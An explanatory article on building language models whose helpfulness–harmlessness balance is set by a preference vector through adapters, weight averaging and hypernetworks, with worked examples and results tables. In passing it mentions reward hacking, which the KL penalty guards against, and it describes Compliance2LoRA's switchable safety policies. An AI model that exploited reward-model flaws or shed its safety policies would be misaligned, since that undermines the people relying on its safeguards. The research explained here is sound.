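# Preference vectors embedded in model parameters through low-rank adapters and hypernetworks

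## What does it mean to write a user's priorities into a model's weights?

A preference-conditioned language model is a single trained model that takes two inputs: the user's prompt and a short list of numbers that set the importance of each of several goals. Changing the numbers changes how the model answers. In one family of designs, the numbers alter some of the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, rather than entering the prompt as text. They usually do this through a small addition to an existing network.

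Developers normally set the balance between goals once. After pre-training a model on large amounts of text, they fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. Training then shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. If the score combines several goals, their balance is the same for every user and stays fixed after training.

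### Two scorers and two users

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual pair of goals. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, trained a model with a separate scorer for each, where higher scores mean more helpful or safer answers. The paper includes three of the model's answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. In one, the model refuses and offers ethical strategies instead (4.7 for helpfulness, 10.6 for harmlessness). In another, it explains price anchoring, which means showing a high "original price" beside a discount, and adds an ethical caveat (8.0 and 7.8). In the third, it explains scarcity tactics and warns against fake countdown timers (5.7 and 5.8).

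Suppose a homework service for teenagers puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, while a lecturer in consumer protection does the reverse. For the homework service, the refusal gets a weighted score of 0.2 × 4.7 + 0.8 × 10.6 = 9.42 and the anchoring answer gets 7.84. For the lecturer, the refusal gets 5.88 and the anchoring answer gets 7.96. The best answer changes only because the weights differ, since the underlying helpfulness and harmlessness scores are the same in both cases.

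Training one reward model on both goals hides this difference. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that human labellers can agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer, yet disagree on which is "better", because they weight the two goals differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collects the two judgements separately for much the same reason. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence that the goals interfere, since its reward model trained on both did not consistently come close to the models trained on one. But the goals don't always conflict. The harmlessness-trained reward model beat the helpfulness-trained one on tests designed to catch answers that look helpful but are imprecise.

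### Preference vectors and the Pareto front

A preference vector, written λ, is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one number per objective. The lecturer's is (0.8, 0.2), with helpfulness first. One particular value of λ is a weighting. The set of all possible preference vectors is the preference simplex: a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. Its corners put all the weight on a single objective. (Liang and colleagues gave the name "Preference Vector" to a merging method in 2026, which is something else.)

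Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up, as in the example above, is linear scalarisation. It turns several objectives into one that ordinary training can maximise. For a language model π, prompts x, responses y and reward models r₁ to r_m, the usual objective is

J_λ(π) = E[ λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λ_m r_m(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own responses. The last term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the probabilities that π assigns to responses have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets its strength. Without the penalty, training can drift towards odd responses that exploit flaws in a reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, let the user vary the strength of this penalty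 as well as the weights on the rewards.

The effect of a weighting depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. If harmlessness scores range over twenty points and helpfulness scores over two, then λ = (0.5, 0.5) produces a model optimised almost entirely for harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras deal with this by standardising each reward before summing.

One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The anchoring answer (8.0, 7.8) dominates the scarcity answer (5.7, 5.8), so no preference vector could make the scarcity answer the best of the three. Neither the anchoring answer nor the refusal dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on λ. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score combinations that nothing else dominates, so moving along it to improve one objective always worsens another.

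In practice the scores are averages over many test prompts, and each point stands for a whole model, or for one model at one weighting. Nobody knows the true front for a large language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, define the front relative to a fixed training procedure, because a better starting model, better data or a better training algorithm could push it outwards. A model that maximises J_λ with every weight above zero lies on the front for its own penalised objectives, since any model dominating it would have a higher weighted sum. It is harder to establish whether every point on the front maximises J_λ for some λ. This is one reason for alternatives such as Tchebycheff scalarisation, which is based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score.

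### Low-rank adapters

A model with billions of parameters leaves a practical problem: which of them should two or three numbers control? Most designs start from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W₀ frozen and learns an update to it as the product of two thin matrices:

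W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so the adapter has 65,536, or 1/256 as many as the full matrix. But BA can change the matrix's output along only eight directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful fine-tuning changes are simple enough to fit within this kind of limit, and on the language models they tested, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

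Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. A constant usually scales BA. After training, an operator can add BA to W₀ and run the result as an ordinary model, with no slowdown, or subtract it again and add a different adapter. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

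An adapter is therefore a natural place to put a user's priorities. Instead of one fixed update, let the update depend on the preference vector:

W(λ) = W₀ + ΔW(λ)

Writing a user's priorities into the weights means that the matrices that process the prompt differ from one user to another, while the prompt and the base model stay the same. The most general way to produce the weight change ΔW(λ) from a preference vector λ is a hypernetwork, which *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) defines as a network that generates the weights of another network. Zhong and colleagues consider it infeasible to generate an entire language model this way, and note that even a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters. Their design, Panacea, uses the preference vector to set only a few numbers inside each adapter.

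### Serving many weightings

The most direct way to satisfy many users is to train a separate model for each weighting. Each model optimises its own J_λ, and the operator picks the one whose weighting is closest to the user's request. *One Model for All* (2026) uses this as a baseline, with five fixed weightings of two objectives. But with weights in steps of 0.1, the number of models grows from 11 for two objectives to 66 for three and 286 for four. A coarser grid requires fewer models but may miss what a user wants, since a small change in preferences can require quite a different model.

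Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one training run per objective. All runs start from the same pre-trained model. One run maximises helpfulness alone and ends at parameters θ₁, another maximises harmlessness alone and ends at θ₂, and so on. The operator then averages the parameters themselves, number by number:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_mθ_m

The result is a single model of the usual size, and changing the mixing coefficients λ requires no further training. The operator can use the user's preference vector directly as λ, or try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the one that scores best for that user.

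It is not obvious that this should work, because neural networks are non-linear and averaging the weights of two good ones often produces a bad one. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random start, varying only the order and random alterations of the training data. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. For all but the smallest network, error midway along the line was as high as random guessing. This rise in error disappeared when the pair shared the early part of training and split afterwards. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small classifier, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. Two networks with no such rise in error between them have linear mode connectivity.

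Rewarded Soups relies on a version of this property for rewards. For every objective, the averaged model must score at least as well as the average of the separate models' scores, taken with the same weights. Starting from the same pre-trained model helps, as a shared early phase of training did for the image classifiers, because it keeps the fine-tuned models close together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that tightens as the distance between them shrinks. Rame and colleagues call the assumption a working hypothesis. They prove that it holds approximately in a simplified case and otherwise rely on experiments.

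In summarisation experiments with LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, averaging the models from two training runs produced a front close to that of models trained separately at many weightings. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186.

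It is less clear how widely the assumption holds. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) lists fine-tuning on different rewards among the known cases of linear mode connectivity, but adds that there are few such cases. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a failure between one pair of low-rank adapters trained for mathematical reasoning. On the line between them, the loss on correct answers rose steeply past the midpoint. This shows that a shared base model does not guarantee linear mode connectivity. It does not refute Rewarded Soups, because the adapters came from different training methods, not different rewards, and the measure also penalises longer answers.

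Even perfect connectivity would not make the average optimal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example with a "model" of just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best point for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). For a user who weights the two rewards equally, averaging these endpoints gives (2, 0), which earns a weighted reward of −3.5. The true optimum, (2, −0.6), earns −2.6. The average falls short because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, and averaging ignores that difference. Other points beat (2, 0) on both rewards at once, even though there is no barrier on the line between the endpoints. For example, (1.6, −0.26) scores about −1.95 on r₁ and −4.15 on r₂, compared with −2 and −5 for (2, 0). Searching for better mixing coefficients helps, but the best point on the line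 still earns only about −2.86. Xie and colleagues get closer to the optimum by training the endpoints on mixtures of the two rewards before averaging.

One can also state the preference weights in the prompt and train the model to follow them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) do this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* with prefixes such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

The remaining approach lets the preference vector set parameters during training as well as afterwards. At each step the training program draws a λ from the simplex, builds the weights W(λ), and has the resulting model answer some prompts. The reward models score the answers, the program combines the scores using the same λ, and it updates the shared trainable parameters φ that produced W(λ). Over many steps this maximises the average of J_λ across weightings:

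maximise over φ: E_λ[ J_λ(π_φ,λ) ]

Here π_φ,λ is the model that φ yields at weighting λ. Unlike in Rewarded Soups, intermediate mixtures generate answers and receive feedback during training. In the two-parameter example, training could detect that (2, 0) is a poor compromise and move the parameters. Wang and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups is weaker at intermediate weightings because it lacks this feedback. The drawback is that one set of parameters has to serve the whole simplex, and it is not guaranteed to have the capacity.

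Karouzos and Aletras, whose system LambdaMix sets its parameters this way, counted what each approach requires for two objectives on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. "Completions" are the responses generated for training.

| Approach | Training runs | Completions | Adapter parameters stored | Weightings served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |
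| Separate models, averaged afterwards | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Weights stated in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| Weights that set parameters (LambdaMix) | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |

"Any" means only that the user may request any weighting, not that the answer will be good or that the request will affect it.

### Measuring coverage and control

Wang and colleagues distinguish two properties one might want in such a model. Its front should lie far out, meaning the model scores well at every balance of priorities, and it should be wide, meaning the user can move along it. They call the second property steerability. The field's standard measure mostly captures the first.

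That measure, hypervolume, is the area (or volume, with three or more objectives) of score combinations that a set of models dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Suppose a model scores (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) at three weightings, and the reference point is (0, 0). Each point covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and overlaps count once. The covered region consists of three columns of width one, with heights 3, 2 and 1, so the hypervolume is 6. If one set of points dominates another, the dominating set always has the larger hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, attribute the measure's popularity to this property, which only hypervolume-based measures are known to have.

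Suppose a model ignores the preference vector and scores (2.5, 2.5) whatever the user asks for. Its hypervolume is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which is higher than the responsive model's, even though it gives the user no choice. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking, with 13 for the responsive model and 12.25 for the unresponsive one. Hypervolumes from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the reference point and the scaling of the scores match.

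The same thing happens with real systems. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents with and without a preference input. In two of three games, an agent with no preference input had the highest hypervolume, by 1.33 to 0.37 in a battle-arena game and by 1.17 to 1.02 in Snake. The effect is milder in language models. When Karouzos and Aletras trained their adapters at a single even weighting and varied λ at test time, hypervolume was 0.820, not far below the full method's 0.874. But helpfulness moved by only 0.12 points across the whole range of weightings, compared with 1.93 for the full method.

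That last quantity, the span, is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on one objective as the preference vector varies. In the toy example, the responsive model has a span of 2 on each objective and the unresponsive one has a span of 0. A larger span is not necessarily better, because the span also widens when a model's lowest score drops. On a task combining mathematics with formatting instructions, a rival system that switches between separately trained adapters had an accuracy span of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for LambdaMix, but the extra range came from lower accuracy, and the rival's hypervolume was smaller.

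Span also doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so it misses reversals, which occur when raising an objective's weight lowers its score. If helpfulness averages 1.0, 1.6, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.0 at five increasing weights from 0 to 1, the span is 2.0 and there is one reversal, from 1.6 to 1.4. The marketing answers also contain a reversal. The refusal, scarcity and anchoring answers came from helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Moving from the anchoring answer to the scarcity answer raises the weight on harmlessness from 0 to 0.5, but the harmlessness score drops from 7.8 to 5.8. A single prompt is weak evidence, and Karouzos and Aletras count reversals in averages over the whole test set. Over eleven weightings on the same 9-billion-parameter model, they found one reversal for LambdaMix and five for the version with weights in the prompt.

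Counting reversals treats a tiny dip like a collapse, and a model whose output doesn't depend on its preference vector has no reversals. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest instead computing the rank correlation between weight and score for each objective, which is 1 if the score always rises with the weight and −1 if it always falls. In Snake, it was −0.66 for one objective, so increasing that objective's weight tended to lower its score. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, however, and it is undefined for a model whose scores never change. Hypervolume, span and some measure of order each miss a failure that another one detects, so a claim that a model is both good and steerable needs all three.

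## How do hypernetworks turn a preference vector into weights?

Generating weights from a preference vector began in multi-task learning, before it was used in language models. In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks that compete for its capacity, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. Each task has a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the preference vector sets how much each loss counts, instead of how much each reward counts. Two groups independently proposed training one hypernetwork to cover all the trade-offs. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, called theirs a Pareto HyperNetwork. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Controllable Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, built a similar system and put more emphasis on changing the trade-off in real time.

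### One training step

A Pareto HyperNetwork involves two networks. The target network does the actual work, such as classifying images, but has no trainable weights of its own. The hypernetwork takes only the preference vector λ as input, and its output is the full set of weights for the target. Navon and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers, followed by a separate output layer for each weight matrix in the target. A training step goes as follows:

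1. Draw a preference vector λ at random from the simplex.
2. Run the hypernetwork, with parameters φ, to get the target's weights: θ = h(λ; φ).
3. Run the target network with these weights on a batch of examples, and compute the loss ℓᵢ on each task.
4. Combine the losses using the same λ: L = λ₁ℓ₁ + … + λ_mℓ_m.
5. Work out how L depends on θ, and through θ on φ, and adjust φ to reduce L.

The program then discards θ and draws a new λ. Only φ carries over from one step to the next.

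A toy example shows the effect of this sharing. Let the target have a single weight θ, with losses ℓ₁ = (θ − 1)² and ℓ₂ = (θ − 3)², and let the hypernetwork be θ = a + bλ₁. The best θ for a given weighting is 3 − 2λ₁, so training should end at a = 3 and b = −2. Suppose it starts at a = 2 and b = 0, which gives every user θ = 2, and the first draw is λ = (0.8, 0.2). The weighted loss is 1, and its slope with respect to θ is 1.2. Since θ = a + 0.8b, the slopes for a and b are 1.2 and 0.96. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes a to 1.88 and b to −0.096.

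For the weighting just drawn, θ drops from 2 to about 1.80, closer to its best value of 1.4. But for λ = (0.2, 0.8), θ also drops, to about 1.86, which is further from its best value of 2.6. Later draws near that weighting will push it back up, and b will become more negative until the two users get suitably different values of θ. Until then, every step taken for one user also disturbs θ for all the others.

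The choice of sampling distribution for λ therefore matters. Navon and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over the simplex, with concentration parameter 0.2. A value of 1 makes all weightings equally likely, and lower values make it more likely that one objective gets most of the weight.

Another version uses λ to set a target ratio between the losses. It searches for a point on the Pareto front where λ₁ℓ₁ = λ₂ℓ₂, so with λ = (0.8, 0.2) the second loss should be four times as large as the first. This version can reach parts of a front that linear scalarisation misses, but it has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find how to weight the gradients.

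### What the first experiments found

Navon and colleagues tested both versions on pictures of two overlapping items, one towards the top left and one towards the bottom right, with the classification of each item as a separate task. Each dataset had 120,000 training pictures and used handwritten digits, pieces of clothing or a mixture. The target network was LeNet, a small image classifier. For comparison, they trained five separate networks at evenly spaced weightings. Hypervolume here measures the region between the losses and the reference point (2, 2), so higher is still better.

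| Method | Digits | Clothing | Mixed | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, linear scalarisation | 2.85 | 2.14 | 2.70 | 45 |
| Five networks, target ratios | 2.85 | 2.15 | 2.67 | 118 |
| Hypernetwork, linear scalarisation | 2.90 | 2.19 | 2.75 | 12 |
| Hypernetwork, target ratios | 2.78 | 2.19 | 2.78 | 27 |

The hypernetworks had an apparent advantage because Navon and colleagues evaluated them at 25 weightings and the separate networks at only five. But this hardly affected the result, since the linear version still scored 2.90, 2.19 and 2.74 at the same five weightings. Navon and colleagues attribute the improvement to sharing parameters across weightings, so the interference in the toy example can apparently also be useful.

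The gains in quality are small, though, and the saving in training time is much larger. Neither version scores best on every dataset, and the target-ratio version had the lowest score of any method on digits. A rival method that starts from trained networks and explores outwards scored 2.88, 2.16 and 2.76, which beats each hypernetwork version on one dataset. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021) reran the digits experiment in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, and both versions scored 2.83, slightly below the 2.85 for networks trained on one task each.

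Navon and colleagues also checked whether the hypernetwork had merely memorised its training weightings. On a robotics problem with seven tasks, they trained it on a fixed grid of weightings and tested it on a second grid, shifted as far from the first as possible. Hypervolume was 0.7337 on the training grid and 0.7336 on the shifted grid.

Lin and colleagues provide better evidence that changing the preference vector λ is useful. They split a dataset of 100 image classes into 20 five-class tasks and set λ to favour whichever task the model was about to perform. Average accuracy was 81.98%. The same hypernetwork design trained with equal weight on every task reached 80.29%, and the best ordinary multi-task network reached 80.52%.

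### The cost of generating weights

A hypernetwork has one output for every weight it generates, and each output connects to every unit in the previous layer. Navon and colleagues used 100 hidden units for the image experiments, so the output layers had about 100 times as many weights as the target network. Ruchte and Grabocka counted 716,000 parameters in the hypernetwork for a classifier with about 6,000.

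Applied to a whole language model with 7 billion parameters, this design would need about 700 billion parameters. Generating only a low-rank adapter helps, but not enough. A model with the dimensions of Llama-7B has 32 layers, each with four matrices of 4096 by 4096 and three of 4096 by 11,008. At rank 8, the adapter needs 65,536 numbers for each square matrix and 120,832 for each of the others, which makes 624,640 per layer and 19,988,480 in total. With 100 hidden units, a hypernetwork that takes a preference vector of only two or three numbers would need about 2 billion weights in its output layers, more than a quarter as many as the language model itself.

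Both groups made the hypernetwork smaller by chunking: it generates the weights in pieces and reuses the same output layer for many of them. Along with λ, it receives a short trainable vector that identifies the current piece. The adapter above would divide into 305 pieces of 65,536 numbers each, and a single shared output layer would need only 6.6 million weights.

Navon and colleagues used chunking to generate the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.4 million parameters. They matched or exceeded the hypervolume of five separate networks with about a fiftieth of the trainable parameters. In four of the five set-ups that Lin and colleagues list, the complete system was 4% to 14% larger than an ordinary multi-task network. In the fifth, a larger network with a pre-trained core, the total rose from 56 million to 96 million parameters, even though the hypernetwork generated only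 the later layers.

Chunking limits how freely the pieces can vary, because every piece that comes from the same output layer is a combination of the same 100 or so patterns. Generating weights also takes time. A batch of street scenes took 98.7 milliseconds to process, compared with 70.6 for the ordinary network. Lin and colleagues changed λ for every batch, but a user who keeps one weighting could generate the weights once and store them.

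### Doing without a generator

Ruchte and Grabocka's method, COSMOS, avoids the problem by using the same weights for every λ and appending λ to the input. For images with two tasks, a small network turns λ into two extra image channels, which the classifier processes with the rest of the image. This resembles stating the priorities in a prompt, except that the input is numeric. COSMOS adds about 5% more parameters. On the digit images it scored 2.94, well above the hypernetworks' 2.83 in the same comparison. It also worked with an 18-million-parameter face classifier, where training took 7% longer than for a single task. Error on two difficult attributes rose slightly, from 24.66% to 25.29%.

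Training on the weighted sum alone gave COSMOS a very narrow front, so changing λ had little effect. Ruchte and Grabocka widened the front by adding a term that rewards a small angle between the vector of losses and λ. As written, this term can work against the weighted sum. At λ = (0.9, 0.1), the weighted sum favours a low first loss, but the angle is smallest when the first loss is nine times the second. The strength of the angle term therefore needs tuning, and Ruchte and Grabocka used values from 0.01 to 8 on different datasets.

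*Pareto Manifold Learning* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2022) also changes the network's weights, but by averaging instead of using a hypernetwork. Its method, PaMaL, stores one full copy of the network per task. Like Rewarded Soups, it averages the copies in proportion to λ, but it does so during training as well as afterwards. Each training step draws λ, averages the copies, weights the task losses by the same λ and updates every copy. PaMaL also draws several weightings for each batch and adds a penalty when a task's loss is higher under a weighting that gives that task more weight. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the method as a special case of a linear hypernetwork, which combines stored parameters instead of generating new ones. It is easier to follow than a deep hypernetwork because each task has its own copy and λ sets that copy's share. But seven tasks require seven copies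 of the network. *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (2024), by the same three researchers, introduces PaLoRA, which replaces the copies with low-rank adapters.

### COS-DPO: a mask on a learned prefix

For language models, one option is to generate far fewer weights, as Panacea does inside each adapter. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues; formerly HyperDPO) instead uses λ to modify a short learned prefix.

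COS-DPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Suppose that, for a prompt x, people preferred response y⁺ to y⁻. The DPO loss is

ℓ = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The constant β, which Ren and colleagues call the temperature, plays the same role as the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning: a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

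Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness give one such loss per objective. Like a Pareto HyperNetwork, COS-DPO draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution at each training step and minimises the weighted sum of these losses. Training uses existing responses, so the model doesn't have to generate any. This saves a lot of computation, but the model gets no feedback on the answers it would produce at intermediate weightings.

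Ren and colleagues feed the preference vector λ into the model through a method they call Hyper Prompt Tuning. The model has a trainable prefix of eight "virtual tokens", which are vectors that don't correspond to any words. Small networks turn λ into two thin matrices, whose product is a mask the same size as the prefix. The system multiplies the prefix by the mask, entry by entry, and places the result in front of the embedded prompt. If the embeddings are 4096 numbers wide and the mask has rank 4, the networks generate 4 × (8 + 4096) = 16,416 numbers, about 1/1,200 as many as the rank-8 adapter needs.

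COS-DPO takes a numeric weighting, λ, as input, as the original hypernetworks do, but λ affects the model less directly because only the prefix depends on it. COS-DPO also trains a low-rank adapter, which is the same for every user.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on 83,400 pairs of responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with 11 separately trained models and with Rewarded Soups, using DPO in each case.

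| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 separate models | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| Rewarded Soups with DPO | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

On the larger model, COS-DPO practically ties with the separate models in hypervolume but trains in one-eleventh of the time. The hypervolumes come from losses on held-out comparisons, so they measure how well a model ranks existing responses. A model can rank a safe answer above an unsafe one without writing safe answers itself.

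COS-DPO also allows some control over the temperature after training. Write s for the trained model's score for a response and s₀ for the starting model's score, where in DPO both are log-probabilities. The loss depends on them only through β(s − s₀), so doubling β and halving s − s₀ leaves it unchanged. An operator who has trained a model at temperature β can therefore compute the scores for any other temperature cβ:

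s_cβ = (1 − 1/c) s₀ + (1/c) s_β

For c = 2, this is the average of the two scores. The formula scales all objectives together. Ren and colleagues propose a version that takes a separate temperature for each objective as an additional input, so that the model can stay close to its starting point on one objective but not on another. Training samples these temperatures at random along with λ. The network needs only their ratios, because the formula sets the overall scale.

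They tried this temperature conditioning only on ranking web-search results, where it could stretch the front along one objective at a time. The basic method also did well on ranking. With five objectives, it reached a hypervolume of 0.00204, compared with 0.00165 for separate models, and trained in 67 minutes instead of 244. But the ranking model was small and took λ directly as an input, so these results are not evidence for the prefix mask.

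### NP-DPO: multipliers from a user's choices

All of these methods assume that users can express their priorities as numbers. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its method, NP-DPO, takes a few of a user's choices between pairs of responses and uses no numeric weighting or list of objectives.

One network turns each comparison into a vector. The system averages these vectors, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter and their number can vary. A second network turns the average into a set of multipliers τ, which modify the language model's parameters:

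θ′ = θ ⊙ τ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a multiplier of 1 leaves a parameter unchanged. The design follows feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which each multiplier rescales a whole feature of a layer, so the hypernetwork can generate far fewer numbers than the model has weights. During training, the program picks a user, gives the hypernetwork some of that user's comparisons and applies the DPO loss to others from the same user. The hypernetwork can reduce the loss only by extracting information from the first group that helps predict the second.

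Kobalczyk and colleagues used the same approach for a reward model, NP-BTL, and tested it on artificial data with two types of users. The two types disagree about half of all pairs, so a model that can't distinguish them is correct about 75% of the time. NP-BTL scored 75.2% with no example choices, 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten. A few comparisons can therefore identify a user's type when there are only two types and the choices contain no noise, but real users are harder to classify. A user can also make NP-DPO slightly more cautious only by supplying different examples, whereas λ could be adjusted directly.

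### Compliance2LoRA: adapters from written policies

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates whole adapters from a set of written safety policies, each of which is either on or off. The eight policies cover subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. Training a separate model for each of the 256 possible subsets would be impractical.

A frozen embedding model first turns the text of each policy into a vector. Trainable attention layers combine these vectors into one, using a mask to exclude any policy that is switched off. Another network converts the combined vector into a low-rank adapter for each of seven types of matrix in the language model. Every layer of the language model uses the same seven adapters, which reduces how many numbers the network must produce. In the Llama-sized example, this would cut the output at rank 8 from 19,988,480 numbers to 624,640.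 Pathmanathan and Huang used rank 32, which requires four times as many.

The training data came from a reasoning model that answered harmful prompts under four conditions: with only the policy relevant to the prompt, no policies, all policies, and all except the relevant one. The hypernetwork was then trained to produce adapters that reproduce these responses without the policy text in the prompt. Finally, a round of DPO trained it to prefer the response that matched the policies selected by the mask.

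With every Compliance2LoRA policy turned on, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to 97.6% of harmful test prompts, according to an automated safety classifier. The unmodified model scored 80.0%. Putting the policies in the prompt gave 93.6%, and fine-tuning a model on all the policies gave 97.0%. Compliance2LoRA used an average of 577 tokens per answer, compared with 2,082 when the policies were in the prompt.

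Pathmanathan and Huang tested unseen subsets by switching off two policies at once, which never happened in training on its own: the masks there covered no policies, one, all but one, or all. A GPT model counted how many of the language model's reasoning traces explicitly considered each of three policies. The counts for the 7-billion-parameter model, before and after, were:

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
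|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | 266 → 61 | 172 → 81 | 97 → 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 266 → 75 | 172 → 183 | 97 → 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 266 → 359 | 172 → 79 | 97 → 66 |

The model mentioned each policy less often when that policy was off, so the hypernetwork does generalise to these new combinations. But the control is imprecise, because between a quarter and two-thirds of the mentions remained, and switching off privacy and sexual content raised the count for misinformation by 35%, even though that policy stayed on. The counts also cover only the model's reasoning, not its final answers. In categories such as violence, answers often stayed safe with the policy off, because the original model already refused such requests.

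## How does Panacea use preferences as singular values?

Panacea copies the preference vector λ directly into every adapter, where each entry sets the strength of one learned direction, so it needs no network to generate weights. Zhong and colleagues tested the design on up to ten objectives and presented it at NeurIPS 2024.

### What a singular value does

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into simple parts:

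M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit vector in the input space, and each u is a unit vector in the output space. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. Each term multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The σ's are the singular values, which are never negative. If U has the u's as its columns, V has the v's as its columns, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the sum can be written as M = UΣVᵀ.

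The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. It triples inputs along (1, 1) and leaves inputs along (1, −1) unchanged. The input (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the output is (3, 3) + (1, −1) = (4, 2). If the singular value of 3 drops to 2, the output becomes (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). Changing one singular value changes how strongly the matrix scales the corresponding input direction, without affecting the other singular directions.

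### One Panacea layer

Where ordinary LoRA adds the product BA to a frozen matrix W₀, Panacea adds a product of three factors, a form that Zhong and colleagues took from an earlier method called AdaLoRA:

W(λ) = W₀ + UΣ(λ)Vᵀ

With m objectives, the diagonal of Σ has k + m entries:

σ₁, …, σ_k, sλ₁, …, sλ_m

The first k entries are learned during training and are the same for every user. The last m entries are the preference vector multiplied by s, a scaling factor learned separately for each weight matrix. The shared entries usually ended up between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled preference weight of 0.5 would have dominated them.

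Suppose k = 8, m = 2 and s = 0.01, and a user moves from λ = (0.5, 0.5) to λ = (0.8, 0.2). The diagonal changes as follows:

- at (0.5, 0.5): σ₁, …, σ₈, 0.005, 0.005
- at (0.8, 0.2): σ₁, …, σ₈, 0.008, 0.002

Eight of the ten entries stay the same. The weight matrix changes by 0.003 × (u₉v₉ᵀ − u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ), which slightly strengthens one direction and slightly weakens another. The published code also multiplies the whole adapter by 512/8 = 64, so the two directions' effective strengths go from 0.32 each to 0.512 and 0.128.

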